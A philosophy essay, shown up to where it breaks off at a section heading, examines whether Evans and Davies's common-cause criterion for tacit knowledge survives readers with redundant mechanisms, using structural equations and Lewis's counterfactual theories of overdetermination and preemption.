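# Overdetermination and preemption as problems for causal criteria of tacit knowledge

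## What the demand for a common cause says

Tacit knowledge of a rule is an inner state that explains why someone's behaviour fits the rule, even if that person could not put the rule into words. Philosophers and linguists have mostly applied the idea to language. English speakers can tell straight away what a new sentence means, or that a string of words is not a sentence, but hardly any of them could write down the rules involved. In work published in the 1980s, the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed a causal condition on such knowledge, the common-cause demand. On their account, a person tacitly knows a rule only if the same state figures in the causal explanation of every output that falls under the rule.

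The demand for a common cause is easiest to apply when a system has a single mechanism for each rule. A mechanism here is a part of the system that can take the inputs a rule covers and produce the outputs it requires. The demand is harder to apply when a rule has two mechanisms. In overdetermination, both mechanisms operate on every input, and either would be enough alone. In preemption, one mechanism produces the outputs while the other serves as a backup that occasionally takes over. Both cases raise the question of whether a person with two mechanisms for a rule has one state that causes all the outputs, two such states, or none.

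### Quine's challenge

The demand is best understood as an answer to a challenge from W. V. Quine, whose *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) distinguished between fitting a rule and being guided by it. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule truly describes it. To guide behaviour, a rule must be among its causes, and Quine held that a rule guides only people who know it and can state it. He imagined boys at two schools in Denmark learning English, one school using an old grammar on the Latin model and the other a streamlined modern grammar. The two grammars pick out exactly the same English sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who studied it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it.

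Quine was criticizing the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers follow rules in a sense somewhere between these two. On Chomsky's view, speakers have one particular grammar in mind, though they cannot say what it is, and a linguist who writes down a different grammar for the same sentences has got something wrong. Quine agreed that speakers must have some general habit for building sentences, since they can produce endlessly many and cannot have learned each one separately. But he doubted that a speaker unconsciously favours one set of rules over another with all the same results.

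Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Quine argued that asking native speakers which division is correct will not help, because the linguist does not yet know what the question means. Any difference between the grammars has to show up in how speakers are disposed to behave, other than in their verdicts on which strings are sentences, since the grammars agree on those. He suggested looking at which transformations or inferences speakers accept. He did not rule out a good answer, but he thought nobody had yet given clear criteria for one.

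### Evans's language of 100 sentences

Evans took up the problem for theories of meaning, using an imaginary language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If a stands for John and F means "is bald", the sentence Fa is true if and only if John is bald.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out two theories of this language. A list theory has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one whole sentence. A compositional theory has 21: ten for what the names refer to, ten for what the predicates are true of, and one for combining them, by which a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the thing named. Both theories assign the same meanings to the 100 sentences. Quine's question is what could make one of them, rather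 than the other, the theory that a speaker tacitly knows.

Evans did not think that speakers believe the axioms in the ordinary sense. Wright explains why with the example of a rat that avoids a food after falling ill from it. The rat does nothing more than avoid the food, whereas people who believe that a food is poisonous can also use that belief in other ways, such as keeping the food away from their families or eating a little more of it each day to build up resistance. Tacitly knowing what a name refers to resembles the rat's condition in that it shows only in understanding sentences with that name. Evans's 1981 paper, *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, describes such a state as "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs", in a passage that *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) reproduces.

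So Evans turned to dispositions, one for each expression with its own axiom. A speaker tacitly knows that a refers to John if and only if the speaker has a certain disposition. If a speaker with this disposition hears a joined to any predicate, and tacitly knows what that predicate is true of, the speaker will judge that the sentence is true if and only if the predicate is true of John. Tacit knowledge of a predicate is defined in the same way, as a disposition to judge correctly what it takes for a sentence to be true when the predicate is joined to any name whose reference the speaker tacitly knows.

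This does not yet favour the compositional theory, because the dispositions are to make judgements about whole sentences, and a list of 100 sentence-sized dispositions would describe the same judgements. Evans answered by taking "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, in which having a disposition means having an underlying state that causes the behaviour. Such a state is a standing state, which is the lasting condition of having a mechanism in place, as opposed to the mechanism's operating on one occasion.

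The demand for a common cause distinguishes the two theories. If the list theory is true of a speaker, the speaker has 100 such states, one for each sentence. If the compositional theory is true, there are 20, one for each name and each predicate. Two of the 20 help explain the speaker's response to any given sentence, and each of the 20 helps explain the responses to ten sentences. The state for the name a, for example, helps explain the responses to Fa, Ga, Ha and the seven other sentences about John.

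There are 20 states but 21 axioms because of how Evans defined the dispositions. Someone who has all ten name dispositions and all ten predicate dispositions already combines names with predicates correctly, so a further state corresponding to the axiom of combination would add nothing. Wright made this mismatch part of a wider case against Evans's account.

### Davies's mirror constraint

Davies developed Evans's suggestion into a general condition, the mirror constraint, which requires the causal structure behind a speaker's abilities to match the structure of derivations in the theory. If the theory uses a single axiom to derive ten results, a single state has to be at work in the speaker in all ten cases. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, called this the best account of tacit knowledge then available. In Heal's formulation, for each proposition in the theory there is an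 element inside the person that mediates between the person's premises and conclusions.

Davies also gives an example about reading aloud, which is easier to work with than Evans's because the inputs are letters and the outputs are sounds. The example has 125 three-letter strings, with five possible letters in each place. Fifteen letter-sound rules, one for each possible letter in each place, determine the pronunciation of all the strings. Three rules apply to every string, and each rule covers 25 strings because there are 25 ways to fill the other two places.

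Two readers, Syst and List, pronounce all 125 strings identically. Syst has a mechanism for each of the 15 rules and combines the three resulting sounds. List has a look-up table with a separate entry for each string and nothing shared between entries. When Syst reads any of the 25 strings that begin with b, the same state helps to produce the first sound. When List reads them, it uses a different entry for each string. Both readers' behaviour fits the rule for initial b, but only Syst tacitly knows the rule.

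List's outputs have causes, just as Syst's do. Each of List's pronunciations has a good causal explanation that involves the entry for that string, but no single state of List is part of all 25 explanations.

### Evidence from learning, loss and revision

Syst and List differ internally, which raises the question of how anyone could detect the difference. Evans thought that a satisfactory neurophysiological account of a speaker's competence would settle the matter. He also proposed two kinds of behavioural evidence that could be used without such an account.

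One kind comes from learning. Speakers whose states match the compositional theory should come to understand new sentences, provided they have met the parts in other sentences. Five strings with no letter in common contain all 15 letters. If Syst can work out which sound belongs to which letter, those five could in principle be enough for it to read the other 120, whereas List has to learn all 125.

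The other kind comes from loss. When speakers lose one sentence through illness, damage or forgetting, they should tend to lose other sentences with the same name or predicate at the same time. If Syst loses its state for initial b, it can no longer read any of the 25 strings that begin with b. If one entry in List's table is damaged, List loses one string. This partly answers Quine, who had asked for dispositions beyond the speaker's verdicts on sentences. Patterns of acquisition and breakdown are observable, and two theories that agree about every sentence can still lead to different predictions about those patterns.

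Davies showed that the evidence from loss is not conclusive. His counterexample, as *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* retells it, is a speaker who stores the meanings of 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient sustain the cells, and a cell that loses its supply loses its contents. The supply has the same layout as the compositional theory, so when it fails, the speaker loses all the sentences with a certain name or all those with a certain predicate, as if an axiom had gone missing. But the nutrients have nothing to do with what the cells hold, and would sustain them just as well if they held anything else.

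The nutrient supply is a common cause of ten responses that share a name, since none of them would occur without it. If any common cause were enough, the nutrient supply would count as tacit knowledge of every rule that a person's behaviour fits. The state must therefore contribute to the responses through the information it carries about the rule.

Davies's remedy was to look at revision as well as loss. Suppose two speakers learn that the name a refers to somebody other than John. The speaker with one state for a has to change only that state, and ten judgements change with it, while the speaker with the grid has to change ten cells. Heal likewise counts changes among the signs of tacit knowledge. If someone gives up or alters one belief that depends on a tacit premise, the other beliefs that depend on that premise should go or alter too. Revision can even separate the compositional theory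 from a close rival with 20 axioms, which has no axiom of combination because each predicate axiom also covers how the predicate combines with names. A change in how names and predicates combine requires one change to the 21-axiom theory and ten to its rival.

This may not be enough. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* points out that someone may yet think of a nutrient story for revision, and that Davies has no full account of what makes a structure carry information rather than merely have effects. These doubts concern which shared states qualify. They don't challenge the claim that a person who tacitly knows a rule must have some shared state behind the responses, or the claim that List has none.

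### Two causes for one effect

In all these cases, each output has a single causal chain. Syst has one mechanism for initial b, and List has one entry for each string. But many effects in ordinary life have a second cause available.

Overdetermination occurs when two causes both operate on one occasion and either would have been enough to produce the effect. For example, two smoke alarms go off at the same moment and wake someone who would have woken to either. Preemption occurs when one cause produces the effect and another, which would otherwise have produced it, does not. If two people are reaching for a lift button and one presses it first, the other sees it light up and doesn't press it.

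In both cases the effect would still have happened without one of the two causes. The sleeper would have woken without the kitchen alarm, and the lift would have come without the person who called it. The cases differ in that the hall alarm also rang, whereas the arm that dropped did nothing to bring the lift.

Both overdetermination and preemption can occur inside a reader. Suppose Syst has a second mechanism for initial b, with its own state. Both mechanisms might run on every string that begins with b, or one might run and the other run only when needed. To decide whether this reader meets the common-cause demand, we need a more exact statement of the demand.

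### Three readings of the demand

Let s stand for states that carry information about the rule and o for outputs that fall under it, and let E(s, o) mean that s figures in the causal explanation of o. The demand for a common cause can mean any of three things.

On the at-least-one reading, there is a state that figures in the explanation of every output under the rule: ∃s ∀o E(s, o). There may be more than one such state.

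On the exactly-one reading, exactly one state helps explain everything a reader says: ∃!s ∀o E(s, o). Here s must be restricted to states that carry information about the rule. Otherwise nobody would meet the demand, since blood supply and wakefulness also help explain everything a reader says.

The some-state-each reading requires every output to have some state in its explanation, though different outputs may have different states: ∀o ∃s E(s, o). This reverses the order of the quantifiers in the at-least-one reading and makes the condition much weaker, just as "everybody in town has a doctor" is weaker than "one doctor treats everybody in town".

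The exactly-one reading implies the at-least-one reading, which implies the some-state-each reading. Neither implication holds in reverse. List satisfies the some-state-each reading for all 15 rules, provided that an entry for a string starting with b counts as carrying information about how to pronounce b. On that reading, the demand would no longer distinguish Syst from List, and Quine's question would remain unanswered.

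### What Evans and Davies wrote

Evans's wording suggests exactly one state for each expression. In the passage that Wright quotes, tacit knowledge of the compositional theory takes "20 such states of the subject", and the explanation of a response to any sentence "involves two of these states". If a speaker has a second state for the name a, at work alongside the first, there are 21 states, and three of them are involved in the response to each of the ten sentences about John. Read literally, Evans's wording implies that this speaker does not tacitly know the compositional theory.

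It seems unlikely that Evans wanted that result. He uses the difference between 20 states and 100 to separate people who understand names and predicates from people who have learned 100 sentences by rote, and someone with a spare state for one name plainly belongs with the former. One can also read his words more generously, as requiring 20 states related to the sentences in this way without ruling out extras.

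Davies's wording is closer to the at-least-one reading. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025), which applies Davies's conditions to neural networks, quotes the key passage from a 1990 paper. Davies considers several transitions from input to output that share a pattern, and asks whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor" that operates as a causal common factor in all of them. The indefinite article allows for a second component that does the same, but the some-state-each reading is ruled out because the component has to be common to the several transitions. Budding contrasts this with a network that has memorised its input-output pairs, where a separate process leads from each input to its output, as in List.

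Davies asks for a component that *operates* in the transitions. A mechanism that is idle while another produces the output does not operate in that transition, even if it was ready to. Anyone who wants to count idle mechanisms towards tacit knowledge will have to go beyond Davies's wording.

Heal's summary of Davies, by contrast, seems to rule out two states for a single axiom. She writes of a "corresponding separate element" for each proposition, and of a causal structure isomorphic to the logical structure of the theory, and an isomorphism matches things one to one. But she is summarizing Davies in a paper about how people predict each other's thoughts, and may not have chosen her words with duplicates in mind. Later in the paper she says that anything that fills the right role in the causal and logical pattern counts as a vehicle of the knowledge, and a duplicate could fill that role.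 Wright, in sketching an alternative to Evans's account, saw no reason in advance to expect axioms and neural states to match one to one.

On balance, the at-least-one reading is better. It distinguishes Syst from List, as the demand is meant to, and it fits Davies's own question. The exactly-one reading oddly implies that a reader who acquired a second copy of a mechanism, and became more reliable as a result, would thereby stop knowing the rule. Still, the exactly-one reading has some support. If the two states for initial b can change independently, a reader might revise one and not the other, and no single state would constitute the reader's grasp of the rule. Revision was supposed to be the mark of tacit knowledge, and this reader would not revise as we would expect someone with a single piece of knowledge to.

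### Why a second mechanism makes the readings differ

The demand for a common cause can be read as requiring at least one such cause or exactly one. As Davies describes them, Syst meets the demand on both readings and List fails it on both, so these cases don't require a choice between the readings. Adding a second mechanism does.

Suppose Syst's two mechanisms for initial b both run on all 25 strings, and either alone would produce the sound. If each counts as a cause of the sound, even though the sound would have occurred without it, then two states figure in all 25 explanations. Syst passes on the at-least-one reading and fails on the exactly-one reading. If neither counts as a cause, because neither made a difference on its own, Syst fails on every reading, including the one that List passes.

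Evans's evidence from loss also becomes harder to use. Damage to one of the two mechanisms would leave all 25 pronunciations intact, so an observer would see the expected loss of all 25 together only if both mechanisms failed.

Preemption raises a different problem. Suppose one mechanism produces the first sound for 20 of the 25 strings and then falters, and a second, idle until then, produces it for the other five. No single state helps explain all 25 outputs. Judged by what actually caused each sound, this reader, like List, fails on the at-least-one and exactly-one readings and passes only on the some-state-each reading. Yet each of the reader's two mechanisms could have handled all 25 strings, while each entry in List's table handles only one.

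## Describing how two mechanisms share one rule

Two mechanisms can share a rule in different ways. For example, one might be a backup that takes over when the other falters, both might run on every string, or each might handle strings that the other cannot. Theories of causation treat these arrangements differently, so it helps to describe them exactly before asking which mechanism causes what.

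The earlier rule for initial b applies to 25 strings and requires a sound written here as /b/. The reader has two mechanisms for this rule, M1 and M2.

### Structural equations

A structural equation specifies how the values of some variables determine the value of another. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, explain the notation with a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, ML is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F is 1 if the forest burns; each is otherwise 0. If either the lightning or the match is enough for a fire, then F = max(L, ML), which is 1 when at least one of them is 1. If a fire needs both, then F = min(L, ML), which is 1 only when both are 1.

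The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. Setting L and ML fixes F, but starting a fire in some other way does not make lightning strike. To find what would have happened without the match, one replaces the equation for ML with ML = 0, leaves the other equations alone and solves again. Halpern and Pearl (2005) point out in *Causes and Explanations* that this makes sense because each equation represents a separate process, which an outside action can change without altering the rest.

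The equations on their own specify only what would happen under each possible intervention, not whether there was a fire or whether the lightning or the match caused it. So we can write equations for a reader without first deciding which mechanism causes the reader's outputs.

Halpern and Pearl distinguish endogenous variables, which have equations in the model, from exogenous variables, whose values come from outside it. Exogenous variables are for the background, such as whether the wood is dry. Only endogenous variables can be causes on their definition, so anything that might turn out to be a cause needs an endogenous variable of its own. For each string, the reader's model has these:

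- P1 is 1 if M1 is in place, and P2 is 1 if M2 is in place.
- R1 is 1 if M1 runs on the string and arrives at /b/, and R2 is the same for M2.
- O is 1 if the reader says /b/.

P1 and P2 represent standing states, while R1 and R2 represent operations on one occasion. The distinction matters for the common-cause demand because M1's run on one string ends before the next string appears, so only a standing state, and no single run, could help to cause all 25 outputs. In an intact reader P1 and P2 are both 1, and removing a mechanism means setting its P to 0.

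### Seven arrangements

**Overdetermination.** Both mechanisms run on all 25 strings, and either would be enough:

R1 = P1, R2 = P2, O = max(R1, R2)

The arrangement in which both mechanisms are needed is a control for the others. For example, M1 might identify the letter and M2 might turn the identified letter into a sound. The equations are the same except for the last, which becomes O = min(R1, R2). Strictly speaking, M1 and M2 are now parts of one mechanism, since neither alone can get from the letter to the sound.

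**Division of labour.** M1 can handle 15 of the strings and M2 can handle the other 10. For example, M1 might work only when the second letter is one of a certain three, and M2 only when it is one of the other two. Let G be an exogenous variable that is 1 for M1's strings and 0 for M2's:

R1 = min(P1, G), R2 = min(P2, 1 − G), O = max(R1, R2)

**Backup.** M2 stays idle as long as M1 works. Let F now be an exogenous variable that is 1 if M1 fails on the string:

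R1 = min(P1, 1 − F), R2 = min(P2, 1 − R1), O = max(R1, R2)

When M1 works, P2 is 1 and R2 is 0, because M2 is in place but not running. If M1 produces 20 of the sounds and M2 produces five, F is 0 for the 20 and 1 for the five. This differs from division of labour because M2 would handle all 25 strings if M1 were missing. Philosophers call this arrangement early preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins, one of whom does not shoot when he sees the other pull her trigger.

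In the race case, both mechanisms start on every string, and the first to finish fixes the output. M1 finishes first on 15 strings and M2 on 10. This is late preemption. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's accurate throw passes through the space where the bottle had been.

A model that records only who throws and whether the bottle shatters has the equation for overdetermination. As Halpern and Hitchcock point out, such a model cannot distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both rocks arriving together. They add a variable for each rock, which records whether it hits the bottle while the bottle is intact. The reader needs similar variables. Let D1 be 1 if M1's answer fixes the output, and D2 be 1 if M2's does. For the 15 strings on which M1 is faster:

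R1 = P1, R2 = P2, D1 = R1, D2 = min(R2, 1 − D1), O = max(D1, D2)

For the other 10 strings, D2 = R2 and D1 = min(R1, 1 − D2). Halpern and Pearl also show how to avoid two sets of equations by giving each moment its own variables. In the reader's case, a mechanism would fix the output at a given moment if it finished then and no earlier answer had fixed the output.

In trumping, both mechanisms finish and produce /b/, but M1's output would prevail if they differed. In the standard example, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who always obey the senior officer, advance.

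Variables with only the values 0 and 1 cannot express this, since they leave no room for conflicting orders. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore use three values. For the reader, let A1 and A2 be the answers of M1 and M2, where 0 means no answer, 1 means /b/ and 2 means some other sound. O takes the same three values:

A1 = P1, A2 = P2, O = A1 if A1 is not 0, and O = A2 otherwise

**A general mechanism with a look-up table.** M1 handles all 25 strings. M2 is a look-up table with separate entries for 20 of them, and both run whenever they can. Let T be an exogenous variable that is 1 if the string has an entry:

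R1 = P1, R2 = min(P2, T), O = max(R1, R2)

P2 is a simplification because the table's 20 entries could go missing one at a time. A more detailed model would replace P2 with 20 variables, each relevant to a single string.

### Which arrangements are overdetermination and which preemption

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, defines both terms without assuming that any one theory of causation is right. The definitions work with any theory that picks out the causes of an outcome in a given model. They also use the but-for test, which a variable passes if the outcome occurred but would not have occurred if the variable had been set to some other value and the equations had determined the remaining values.

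An overdetermining cause is a variable that is a cause under the chosen theory but fails the but-for test. A putative cause is a variable that would pass the test in some altered version of the case. The altered version may change the values of variables that are causes under the theory and may hold other variables at their actual values, but the putative cause must keep its actual value. A preempted cause is a putative cause that is not a cause under the theory.

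To sort the arrangements, we need a theory of causation. An everyday one is enough, on which a mechanism's standing state is a cause of an output if the mechanism runs and nothing stops its answer from becoming the output.

On this view, when both mechanisms run on all 25 strings, they are overdetermining causes. Each counts as a cause, but removing either alone would make no difference. The same is true of the general mechanism and the look-up table on the 20 strings that have entries. On the other five, M1 passes the but-for test and the table is not even a candidate cause.

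In the backup arrangement, M1 preempts M2 for every output that M1 produces. M2 didn't run, so it doesn't count as a cause, but if we set P1 to 0, M2 runs and the output depends on it. On any string where M1 fails, M2 passes the but-for test and there is no preemption. In the race, the winner preempts the loser on every string. M1 wins on 15 strings and M2 on 10.

When two mechanisms divide the labour, each handling its own share of the strings, there is neither overdetermination nor preemption. For each string, one mechanism passes the but-for test, and no permitted change would make the other handle that string. Cases where both mechanisms are needed also involve neither overdetermination nor preemption, because both mechanisms then pass the but-for test.

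Dyrkolbotn uses "overdetermining" more broadly than usual. When M1 works and M2 is its backup, M1 counts as an overdetermining cause because M2 would have replaced it. The two arrangements differ in the status of M2, which is a second overdetermining cause when both mechanisms run and a preempted cause when it is held back.

The results also depend heavily on which theory of causation we use in the definitions. Suppose we use the but-for test. In the backup arrangement, M1 then doesn't count as a cause of the outputs it produces. But if we hold M2 idle, as it actually was, the output does depend on M1. So M1 is a putative cause that fails the test, which makes it a preempted cause, while M2 is not even a putative cause. This result is backwards because of the but-for test, not the definitions.

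### Trumping and evidence of blocking

Trumping is harder to classify. The everyday view doesn't help, because it is unclear whether M1's priority blocks M2's answer when the two answers agree.

Dyrkolbotn proposes that "preemption requires proof", meaning that a putative cause should count as a cause unless some further variable, which is not itself a cause, shows that something blocked it. In the backup arrangement, R2 = 0 shows that M2 never ran. In the race, D2 = 0 shows that M2's answer came too late on the strings where M1 answered first.

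The principle comes from a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Dyrkolbotn concludes that Jane contributed to the death too. Julie's dose was enough alone, but nothing in the story shows that it preempted Jane's, or that anything else stopped Jane's poison from working.

The model of trumping also has no variable that shows M2 was blocked. By this principle M2 should count as a cause, which makes trumping more like overdetermination. Someone who thinks M2 was preempted would have to add a stage to the model at which the reader discards M2's answer. The reader has such a stage if it always discards M2's answer once M1's arrives, but not if it compares the answers and consults their ranking only when they conflict.

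In trumping, too, the but-for test gives different results for a mechanism's operation and its standing state. Changing M1's answer to another sound would change what the reader says, so the answer passes the test. M1's standing state fails it, because without M1 the reader would still say /b/ on the basis of M2's answer. The common-cause demand applies to the standing state, so M1's priority over M2 does not by itself show that the demand is met.

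### What each arrangement loses

The equations also show how many of the 25 outputs the reader would lose if M1, M2 or both were missing. Backup has two rows because the losses depend on whether M1 ever fails.

| Arrangement | M1 removed | M2 removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Overdetermination | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Backup, M1 never fails | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Backup, M1 fails on 5 strings | 0 | 5 | 25 |
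| Race | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Trumping | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| General mechanism with a table of 20 entries | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Both needed | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Overdetermination, the race, trumping and a backup for a mechanism that never fails all show the same losses when an experimenter removes the mechanisms one at a time and then together. These removals therefore cannot distinguish the four cases, even though M2 runs on every string in the first three and on none in the backup case.

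Two other rows match if we swap the names M1 and M2. When a backup handles the five strings on which another mechanism fails, removing one loses five outputs and removing the other loses none. The same is true of the general mechanism and its look-up table. An experimenter won't usually know in advance which component is which. Yet the difference between the backup and the table matters a great deal for tacit knowledge, since the backup can apply the rule to any of the 25 strings, while the table is only a list like the one List uses.

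Evans expected people who tacitly know a rule to lose its outputs together. When two mechanisms share a rule, removing one has that effect only if both are needed, and then they are two parts of one mechanism. Suppose an illness has a one in ten chance of destroying any given mechanism, independently of the others. A reader with one mechanism for initial b would lose all 25 strings together in one case out of ten, but a reader with two general mechanisms would do so in only one case out of a hundred.

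Redundancy can also produce misleading evidence. If the reader with a look-up table loses M1, it loses five strings at once. After that, each damaged entry removes one more string, just as it would for List. Someone who first tested this reader after it lost M1 would have no reason to suspect that it had ever had a general mechanism.

Removing both mechanisms also doesn't show whether they are general mechanisms or look-up tables. All 25 outputs disappear in every row, as they would if List lost its whole table. Two complete look-up tables, each with all 25 strings, would give the same row as overdetermination between two general mechanisms. Telling these cases apart would require removing one mechanism, damaging parts of the other, and checking whether the strings disappear one by one.

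Timing can help distinguish a race from overdetermination, but not conclusively. If M1 is removed after a race, the reader should be slower on the 15 strings where M1 used to finish first. If both mechanisms used to finish together, there should be no delay. But Collins, Hall and Paul, in a survey of counterfactual theories of causation, describe a race between two signals in which the winner slows the loser just enough that the loser, if left alone, would have arrived exactly when the winner did. If M1 slowed M2 in this way, removing M1 would neither delay nor eliminate any output.

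One could also alter a mechanism's answer instead of removing the mechanism. Suppose that M1 starts to give /d/ for initial b. In the race the reader would get 15 strings wrong, the ones M1 wins. With trumping the reader would get all 25 wrong, and likewise with a backup, provided that M2 stays idle whenever M1 gives any answer, right or wrong. The equations for overdetermination yield no prediction, because they allow a mechanism to give only /b/ or nothing and don't specify how the reader would resolve a conflict. Altering M1 therefore distinguishes the race from trumping and backup, but to distinguish trumping from backup one would have to find out whether M2 was running.

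## The counterfactual test and Lewis's repairs

Whether a reader with two mechanisms meets the common-cause demand depends on which mechanism causes which outputs, and so on what causation is. The simplest theory uses the but-for test as a definition, so that one event causes another if and only if the second would not have happened without the first. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, calls this the simple theory. The theory gives a sensible result for a reader with one mechanism for initial b. Without the mechanism, the reader would not say /b/ for any of the 25 strings, so the mechanism helps to cause all 25 outputs.

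Suppose M1 and M2 both run on every string, so that neither passes the but-for test. On the simple theory, neither mechanism causes any of the outputs, and the reader fails the demand however we interpret it. So a reader with a spare mechanism would know less than a reader without one. Worse, an injury that destroyed M2 would give the reader tacit knowledge of the rule, even though M1 would be unchanged and the reader would pronounce every string as before.

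Most philosophers blame the counterfactual analysis of causation for the problem of preemption. David Lewis proposed the most influential repairs, in 1973, 1986 and 2000. Coady (1999) disagrees with the majority, and argues in *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* that the debate about how to repair the analysis is premature.

### From events to standing states

Lewis's theories are about events, such as a throw or a shattering, while the common-cause demand is about standing states. But Lewis (2004) is willing to count a state as a cause. In an example from *Causation as Influence*, the initial state of a man's brain is a cause of what he does next. We can likewise treat M1's being in place just before a string appears as an event.

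The words "just before" are needed because Lewis requires a cause and its effect to be distinct, which means that they don't overlap and neither implies the other. M1's running logically implies that M1 is in place at the time, but not that it was in place a moment earlier.

This gives us 25 events, one for each string, but the demand is for one state. To connect them, we need a further principle, that a standing state figures in the causal explanation of an output if its being in place beforehand was a cause of that output. A reader meets the demand if a single state does this for all 25 strings. Lewis's theories don't specify what makes it the same state each time.

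Counterfactual theories don't distinguish causes from background conditions, so on these theories being in place can be a cause, even though it might seem to be a background condition. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) lists the gunpowder in the guns among the causes of an execution by firing squad, though people would rarely mention it.

### Chains of dependence

In "Causation" (1973), Lewis counts one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before, even if the last does not depend on the first.

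Hitchcock gives the example of an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee. If the assassin hadn't done it, a backup would have, so the death doesn't depend on what the assassin did. But if the backup has gone home by the time the victim lifts the cup, the death then depends on the poison in the cup, which depends on the assassin.

The same reasoning works for a reader whose second mechanism is a backup, provided that M2 stands down before M1 has finished its work. Let V be 1 if M1's answer reaches the voice. On a string where M1 works:

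R1 = P1, V = R1, R2 = min(P2, 1 − R1), O = max(V, R2)

V depends on M1 being in place, because V would otherwise have been 0. The sound depends on V, because M2 was already inactive and the reader would have said nothing if V had been 0. This chain of dependence makes M1 a cause of the sound. M2 is not a cause, because nothing that happened depended on it.

This calculation relies on Lewis's rule against backtracking. When we suppose that an event did not happen, we hold the earlier history fixed, even if the event's absence would then take a small miracle. Without this rule, one might argue that if M1's answer had not reached the voice, M1 must have failed earlier, in which case M2 would have run.

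Chains of dependence therefore identify the right causes when there is an ordinary backup. But the reader meets the demand only if M1 never fails, because M1 does not cause the sounds that M2 supplies.

This repair fails if the backup can still take over at any point. Bernstein's *A Closer Look at Trumping* describes a remote-controlled rock that lies on the ground while another rock flies towards a window. The rock on the ground is quick enough to break the window on time if the flying rock fails at any point. Similarly, M2 might step in only if M1's answer does not reach the voice, so that R2 = min(P2, 1 − V). The sound would then not depend on any stage of M1's work, so there would be no chain of dependence. The race has the same problem, because the slower mechanism's answer would have fixed the output if the faster one's had failed to do so, even at the last moment.

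Chains can also produce too many causes. They make causation transitive, so whatever causes a cause of an event also causes the event. In one of the many counterexamples critics have offered, Michael McDermott describes a dog that bites off a right-handed man's right forefinger, after which the man sets off a bomb with his left hand instead. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and his using it caused the explosion, but it sounds wrong to say that the bite caused the explosion. Lewis insists that it did. He thinks we resist saying so because the bite made no difference to whether the bomb went off, and that we should already know from cases of preemption that causes need not make such a difference.

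Transitivity could make the common-cause demand too easy to meet. Suppose M1 sends an error signal whenever it fails, and M2 runs only when it receives the signal. On the five strings where M1 fails, M1's presence causes the signal, the signal causes M2 to run, and M2 produces /b/. By transitivity, M1 is a cause of all 25 outputs, even though it supplied no information about how to pronounce b on those five strings. The demand has to exclude causal contributions of this kind, just as it excludes Davies's nutrient supply.

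### Quasi-dependence and the larger event

In postscripts published in 1986, Lewis tried to deal with races by comparing them with simpler cases. In the actual case, Suzy's rock hits the bottle before Billy's can. The simpler case has the same throw, flight and impact but no Billy, so the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. Lewis thought that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature, so if this one is causal without Billy, it is also causal with him there. He therefore said that the actual shattering quasi-depends on Suzy's throw.

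On the quasi-dependence account, whichever mechanism finishes first on a given string is a cause of the output. Without the other mechanism, the same process would have led to the same sound, and the sound would have depended on that process. The slower mechanism is not a cause, because its process never gets as far as fixing the output. Quasi-dependence also handles the case in which M2 is a backup that monitors M1, because M1's process is complete whether or not M2 is monitoring it.

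As Schaffer points out, quasi-dependence implies that each overdetermining cause is a cause in its own right. When M1 and M2 both produce a sound, each does so through a process that would have been enough alone, so each state is a cause of all 25 outputs, which satisfies the at-least-one reading of the demand.

But Lewis did not think it clear that each overdetermining cause is a cause. According to Schaffer, in 1986 he favoured the view, on theoretical grounds, that two such causes produce the effect only together. The cause is then a larger event made up of both, which in the reader's case would be M1 and M2 both being in place. If we remove this larger event completely, so that neither mechanism is in place, the reader says nothing. The larger event therefore passes the but-for test for all 25 strings.

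The larger event made up of M1 and M2 would pass the test in every other arrangement too, and so would List's whole table. If any such combination could serve as the common cause, List would meet the demand for one. A defender of the larger event would therefore need an independent reason to treat M1 and M2, but not List's entries, as a single state.

Lewis later called quasi-dependence "a bad idea" and gave five reasons for abandoning it. One is that some causes work by preventing something that would have prevented the effect. In Ned Hall's example, a fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. If the interceptor had been about to receive an order to turn back, the bombing would not have depended on the pilot. Whether the pilot is a cause therefore depends on more than what happens between the shot and the bombing.

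A reading mechanism could work this way. Suppose the reader's voice is already prepared to produce /b/, and M1's function is to suppress a rival mechanism that would otherwise make it produce /d/. Whether M1 is a cause of the sound then depends on whether the rival was about to interfere, which we can't learn by examining M1's own process.

The other reason is trumping, a kind of preemption that Schaffer introduced in *Trumping Preemption* (2000). In his main example, the laws of magic make the first spell cast on a day take effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at midday to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell in the evening. At midnight the prince becomes a frog. Schaffer holds that only Merlin's spell is a cause, even though nothing interrupts Morgana's. But quasi-dependence also counts Morgana's spell as a cause, because it would have worked alone. Likewise,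 in a reader where M1's answer trumps M2's, quasi-dependence counts M2 as a cause too.

### Influence

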